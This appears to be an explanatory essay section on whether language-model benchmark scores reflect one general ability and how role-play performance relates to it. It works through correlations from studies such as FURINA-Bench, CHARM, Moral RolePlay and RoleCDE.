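A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (exactly together). In principal component analysis, researchers rescale the scores so that every test varies equally between models, then find the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation. This sum is the first component. Factor analysis has a similar aim but allows for variation unique to each test, such as measurement error.

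Suppose researchers give many models tests of history, law and maths, and every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*. The first component then captures (1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3 of the variation:

| Tests | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|
| History, law and maths, all unrelated | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| History, law and maths, with correlations of 0.8 | 2.6 ÷ 3 = 87% |
| The same three, plus a role-play test unrelated to any of them | 2.6 ÷ 4 = 65% |

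In the last row, the role-play test has a weight of zero in the first component. A researcher could truthfully report that one component explains 65% of the variation between models, even though that component can't predict role-play scores at all.

### The general factor in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made an early attempt at this with 29 models. Before then, there had been too few capable models for the method to work. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. Three more analyses followed in 2026: Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model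 evaluations*. All four of these later studies found one dominant component or factor:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that the tests share |

In humans, the first component usually captures 40% to 60% of the variance. Krakauer's five tests cover general knowledge, science, maths and coding, and Kearns's 19 are reasoning and language puzzles, so neither result shows whether role-play depends on the same factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that an unusual test can fall outside this common factor. Scores on their visual pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, though they tested only ten models.

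Part of the general factor comes from which models researchers compare. Krakauer points out that early models do badly on everything while late ones do well, so almost any two tests will correlate highly in a sample that spans several years. Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. This could be a sign of specialisation, but the later group had only four models. With so few, the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated, and it will usually capture much more.

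Model size also explains some of the overlap between tests, but not most of it. When Kearns statistically removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size, because it split into three factors (41%, 36% and 14%) in an analysis that took size into account. However, that analysis also transformed the test scores to fit an S-shaped curve, and the transformation alone produced nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Whether the data seem to contain one ability or three therefore depends partly on how the researcher scales the scores.

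A large first component doesn't have to measure ability. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that one component captured 47.1% of the variation in 45 scores from models' answers to psychological questionnaires. These scores reflect how models describe themselves rather than how well they perform tasks.

### What remains after the general component

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in the index data besides general capability. The first component captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant but easy to interpret. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

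Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at maths.

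The difference between a contingent world and a deep one matters for role-play because developers have less reason to improve role-play than coding or maths. In a contingent world, a company that neglected role-play could produce a model that was excellent at everything else but poor at playing characters, whereas in a deep world its models would get better at playing them anyway.

### A correlation of 0.93

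The role-play benchmarks described earlier contain enough data to calculate some correlations directly. FURINA-Bench is a natural place to start, because Wu and colleagues scored the same models on factual recall and conversational ability, using different test lines for each. These are the English scores:

| Model | Factual recall | Conversational ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.92 | 8.63 |
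| Qwen3-8B | 12.00 | 10.55 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 13.39 | 11.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.44 | 15.29 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 27.47 | 27.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.01 | 12.48 |
| CoSER-70B | 10.42 | 9.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.99 | 23.16 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 35.45 | 28.08 |
| GPT-4o | 22.94 | 26.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.27 | 19.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.18 | 32.50 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.98 | 30.41 |
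| Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning | 29.72 | 27.71 |
| o3 | 35.31 | 42.68 |

To calculate the correlation, we subtract the column average from each score, giving a deviation *x* for factual recall and *y* for conversational ability. Then

*r* = (sum of *xy*) ÷ √(sum of *x*² × sum of *y*²) = 1,269 ÷ √(1,278 × 1,447) = 0.93.

The Chinese scores for 12 models give 0.95. There are several reasons to be cautious about this apparently strong support for a single ability.

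GPT-4.1 judged both qualities, so a bias toward a certain model's style would raise both of that model's scores. Suppose this bias accounts for a share *s* of the variation in each score, and the rest comes from two abilities whose true correlation is *ρ*. The measured correlation is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*ρ*. A true correlation of 0.86 would produce the measured 0.93 if *s* is 0.5, as would a true correlation of 0.65 if *s* is 0.8. If the abilities were unrelated, the bias would have to account for 93% of the variation, which is hard to believe. GPT-4.1 also judged reflective reasoning, and that score has a lower correlation with factual recall, 0.76, so sharing a judge doesn't make all scores agree equally.

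The wide range of models also raises the correlation. Six of them scored below 14 on factual recall and below 16 on conversational ability, and much of the correlation comes from the gap between these six and the rest. Among the eight models that scored above 20 on factual recall, the correlation falls to 0.73. Even when the overall correlation is high, individual models can differ widely. Qwen3-235B with reasoning and o3 are almost equal on factual recall, but o3 is nearly 15 points ahead on conversational ability.

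Finally, this benchmark scores factual recall as part of role-play, and the score includes knowledge of the character's world. The correlation of 0.93 is therefore between two aspects of role-play, so it doesn't show that role-play and factual accuracy rise together. Hallucination rates are closer to a measure of accuracy, and Wu and colleagues conclude from them that role-play and reliability trade off. For famous characters, though, the correlation between role-play scores and hallucination rates is weak, and it has opposite signs in Chinese and English.

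### A correlation of −0.40

The equivalent calculation for CHARM gives the opposite impression. Han and colleagues measured how often six models recognised the boundary of a character's knowledge, and how often they kept to it by declining to answer. On average, the models recognised it 86.1% of the time and kept to it 44.4% of the time. These are the deviations from those averages, in percentage points:

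| Model | Recognising (*x*) | Keeping (*y*) | *xy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +5.2 | −25.5 | −132 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +7.9 | +20.0 | +157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.0 | −6.9 | −55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.7 | −3.3 | −6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −23.5 | +15.1 | −354 |

The products add up to about −390, so *r* = −390 ÷ √(709 × 1,337) = −0.40. Taken at face value, this correlation means that models better at recognising the boundary tend to be worse at keeping to it.

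But most of the total comes from Qwen3-8B, and without that model the correlation is +0.16. If we drop Gemini 3.5 Flash instead, the correlation is −0.78. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the original figure runs from about −0.91 to +0.61, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction or with none.

A ceiling effect makes the problem worse. Every model except Qwen3-8B recognised the boundary 86.9% to 94.1% of the time. When a test is this easy, good and very good models get nearly the same score, which leaves little variation to correlate with another score. Qwen3-8B, the only model below the ceiling, then largely determines the result. A harder recognition test might show a clear relationship among the other five.

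Han and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so a judge's preferences could not have made the two scores agree more closely. This avoids the main problem with the FURINA-Bench figure, but six models are still far too few to estimate a correlation.

### Strong models and weak performances

Some benchmarks compare role-play with general strength more directly. An early one, *PersonaGym*, tested ten models with 200 personas and 10,000 questions and scored each from 1 to 5. Samuel and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4.1 scored the same as Llama 3 8B, a much older and weaker model, and conclude that larger and more complex models aren't necessarily better at playing personas.

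However, a single tie is weak evidence. The two models may have had different strengths that happened to average to the same score, and the other scores fit a general scale better. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), GPT-4.5 scored highest, at 4.51, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, scored lowest, at 3.64.

The Moral RolePlay benchmark provides more data. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 models play 800 characters from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, is at the highest level, and Joffrey, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*, is at the lowest. A judge listed each way in which the portrayal contradicted the character's traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

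5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the total severity, *M* is the severity of the worst contradiction and *T* is the number of times the character spoke. The last term compensates for the extra opportunities for error in a longer dialogue.

Models averaged 3.21 when playing moral paragons, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed characters and egoists, so the difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than outright evil. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. Reasoning didn't help with villains, since the seven models tested both ways averaged 2.57 with it and 2.59 without.

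Yi and colleagues then compared the villain scores with the models' ratings on Arena, a leaderboard based on which chatbot answers people prefer. GLM-4.6 played villains best but was tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning was joint first on Arena but 14th as a villain. The correlation between the two measures across all 18 models, calculated from the published scores, is 0.04.

This is better evidence against a single scale than the PersonaGym tie, but the models were all fairly strong. Their Arena ratings ranged from 1380 to 1451, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins only about 60% of comparisons. A narrow range lowers a correlation, as a ceiling does. With 18 models, the correlation also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about −0.43 to 0.50. A fairer test would add weaker models and compare the correlation for villains with the one for heroes. If Arena ratings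 predicted how well models play heroes but not villains, the problem would be specific to villainous roles.

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. The Claude models' low rankings fit this explanation, and Jun and colleagues also found that models did much worse with immoral characters. But two models less known for cautious safety training, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, played villains worse than any Claude model. Villains may also be harder to write, because a convincing liar needs a hidden plan as well as cruelty. Without human actors or writers for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from safety training.

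### When the role conflicts with trained values

A model may play a role poorly because it won't make the choices the role calls for, even if it could. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song et al., 2026) tests this with 23,871 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with the values that developers usually train into models. In one scenario, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. The model chooses one of two options and explains why. A judge records whether the model followed the role's values or its trained ones, and whether it seriously weighed the other side.

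Most of the 17 models usually chose their trained values over the role. GPT-4.1 sided with the role in 58.5% of dilemmas, GPT-5.1 in 24.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.6%. The rate fell from 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 23.0% for its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The rate doesn't rise with general capability, since GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are stronger than the models they replaced. The figure for GPT-5.1 may be low, because its published shares for the four kinds of decision add up to only 85%. If the other 15% are answers the judge couldn't classify, excluding them would raise the figure to 29%.

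The models' choices hardly changed between easy, medium and hard dilemmas. If siding with the role were a skill that some models lacked, we would expect those models to do it less often as the dilemmas got harder. The stable rates look more like a default preference. Lai and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on answers that favoured the role, which made the models side with it more often. The researchers report that the fine-tuning preserved the models' general reasoning and role-playing performance.

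However, siding with the role in these dilemmas isn't always better acting. GPT-4o wrote the role's values and was instructed to make them oppose the ethical ones, so a compliance officer might be expected to put speed before the rules. Many real compliance officers would report the problem, and a model that does so could be playing the part well. The scores are therefore better evidence that models differ in their defaults than that some are worse at playing roles.

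### Separate abilities or different defaults?

General strength predicts role-play very unevenly, and two explanations are plausible. Knowing facts and playing a role may be separate abilities that usually improve together because developers work on both. Or they may draw on the same ability, but developers train models towards different goals, so some models hold back, correct the user or return to the assistant persona even when they could play the role.

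The second explanation fits the RoleCDE results. It also fits the CHARM results for GPT-4o, which declined far more often once the question of what the character knew had come up in the same conversation. It is less convincing for Qwen3.5-9B, which kept revealing secrets in Zhang's scenes even after being explicitly told to keep to what the character knew. The maths experiment by Oh and colleagues fits either explanation. Rewarding correct answers without personas made the model better at maths and worse at role-play, which could mean the two are separate abilities or that training strengthened the model's default voice.

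The most direct way to distinguish the explanations would be to test every model twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once after trying to get its best performance with clear instructions, examples and a little fine-tuning. If models differ mainly in their defaults, their role-play rankings should move much closer to their general rankings in the second test. If the abilities are separate, some strong models should still play roles badly. The fine-tuning would have to use different characters and situations from the test, or it might teach the model the answers.

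It would also help to have a larger set of scores, from several tests of facts and several of role-play, with different judges for each and some tests that a program can score. The models should come from the same period. If role-play scores from different judges correlated much more strongly with one another than with scores for facts, that would be evidence for a separate role-play factor. About 50 models would be enough for a useful estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.6 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.75.
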